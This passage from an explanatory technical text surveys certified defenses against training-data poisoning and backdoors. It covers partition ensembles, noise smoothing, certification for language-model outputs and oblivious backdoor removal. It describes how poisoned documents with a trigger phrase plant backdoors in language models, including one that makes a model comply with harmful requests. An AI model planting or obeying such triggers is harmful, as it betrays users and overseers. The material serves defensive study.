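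If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and drawing a white 3-by-3 square on a black background is a change of size 3. This limit therefore barely helps even a defender who knows that the trigger is such a square.

Adding noise to the test image has one advantage over DPA. The certificate then compares the triggered image to the same image without the trigger, so it also rules out natural triggers within the size limit.

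Rose and Oprea tested clean-label backdoors on a task with only the digits 1 and 7, allowing changes of size 1 to both training and test images. With 2% of the training set poisoned, over 45% of test images were still provably classified correctly. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% was poisoned. However, a classifier that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be provably correct on about half of the test images at any level of poison.

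When the attacker could also change labels, the certificates on this task covered up to 3.5% poison. Changing labels at random helped only on two-class tasks, because the label is the classifier's only information about what to learn from an image.

### Poisoned documents and language models

Whether a radius of 10 or 500 is useful depends on how many examples an attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens.

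Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples had about the same effect whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

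In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data. Certificates are also stated in numbers of examples. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, DPA would need at least 500 partitions, even if all the models agreed. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each partition would have 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

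The certified answers also couldn't depend on anything found in 250 or fewer documents, such as facts about a village that only 200 web pages mention. Large models can learn such facts from a few documents, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the same efficiency helps explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents still works as models and datasets grow.

However, 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

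Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, partition only the data used after pretraining, so they don't have to train many models from scratch. They also address a problem specific to text, that many different answers are equally harmless, by distinguishing *stability*, meaning that the attacker can't change the answer at all, from *validity*, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. They certify validity with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

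Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. Twelve choose "Sorry", eight choose "I" and none chooses "Sure". Two changed votes could produce a tie between "Sorry" and "I", so the result is stable against only one change. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both other words. After six changes, "Sure" has at most six votes and at least one of the others still has seven or more. The attacker therefore needs at least seven changes to get the harmful reply, though far fewer could produce a different harmless reply.

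In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median validity radius was 249, almost the maximum possible. But running all 500 models in sequence on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

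The certified radius of 249 covers only the examples used for fine-tuning, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues were part of the pretraining data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so every copy could inherit a backdoor planted during pretraining, and the attacker might win all 500 votes.

Ghitu and Wicker also divided data on human preferences between answers into 20 partitions. For OLMo-1B, a small language model, they could certify that changing nine examples would not alter the first token of the reply for 45.54% of prompts. For 54.78%, they could certify that the first token would not become that of an answer they had marked as potentially unsafe. For Gemma2-2B, the figures were only 9.6% and 26.19%.

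The ensembles resisted actual attacks much better than these certificates guarantee. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to influence what OLMo-1B wrote about Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.73% on the ensemble. That much poison reaches every partition, so no certificate applies. The ensemble may have resisted anyway because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, perhaps too few to teach it the behaviour reliably.

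### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Partitioning and smoothing require the defender to control training. A client who buys a finished model needs a different defense, especially since a seller can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that the client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

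The method relies on *random self-reducibility*, which means that one can compute the answer for a particular input from the answers for random inputs. In their introductory example, a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

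1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of the first two answers.

If all three are correct, u cancels and the result is x + y. For example, with n = 100, x = 27, y = 45 and u = 90, the first answer is 17 and the second is 55. Their sum is 72, which equals x + y.

All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, without ever learning which inputs P gets wrong. After about 100 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is around 1%.

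This version works because the errors are random. An attacker could corrupt every addition with a sum of 72, and the third step would then always fail for 27 + 45. A linear function allows a safer procedure, because

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u),

and the user can do the subtraction without the model. Modulo n, both x + u and u are uniformly random, so the attacker can't tell which x the user has in mind. If the backdoor affects 1% of inputs, at most 2% of attempts go wrong. For real numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have to choose the random inputs more carefully, so that each one looks like an ordinary input to the model.

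Ordinary smoothing of a finished model lacks this protection. It queries the model on many inputs close to x, and a malicious seller can corrupt the model's outputs on all of them with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy. Random self-reduction spreads the queries over all ordinary inputs, and the seller must leave the outputs on most of those uncorrupted to keep the model accurate.

The method's corrected answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Like a certificate, the method guarantees this sameness but does not guarantee that every answer is correct. The attacker may choose the input, unlike in the game with a randomly drawn trigger.

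The method assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, but it assumes a lot about the true relationship between inputs and labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for labels that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input's bits. They also prove that no method of this type can work for every distribution of data. The rule for linear functions has no obvious counterpart for photographs, because adding a random picture to a picture of a frog doesn't produce a picture whose label would help identify the frog.
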